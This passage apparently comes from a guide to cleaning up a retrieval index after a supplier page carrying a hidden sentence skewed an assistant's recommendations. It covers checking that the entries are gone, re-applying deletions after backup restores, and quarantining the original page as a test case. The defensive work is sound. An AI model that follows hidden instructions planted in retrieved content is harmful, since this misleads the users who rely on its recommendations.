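To verify the removal, the operator searches for the old identifiers and the hidden sentence, then repeats the questions that led to the six recommendations. Some databases only mark entries as deleted and clear them later, and restoring a backup can bring them back, so the operator needs to keep the list of deletions and reapply it after any restore. If the company still needs the supplier's prices, the pipeline can index the visible page under a new identifier. The original stays in quarantine and becomes a test case for the next update.
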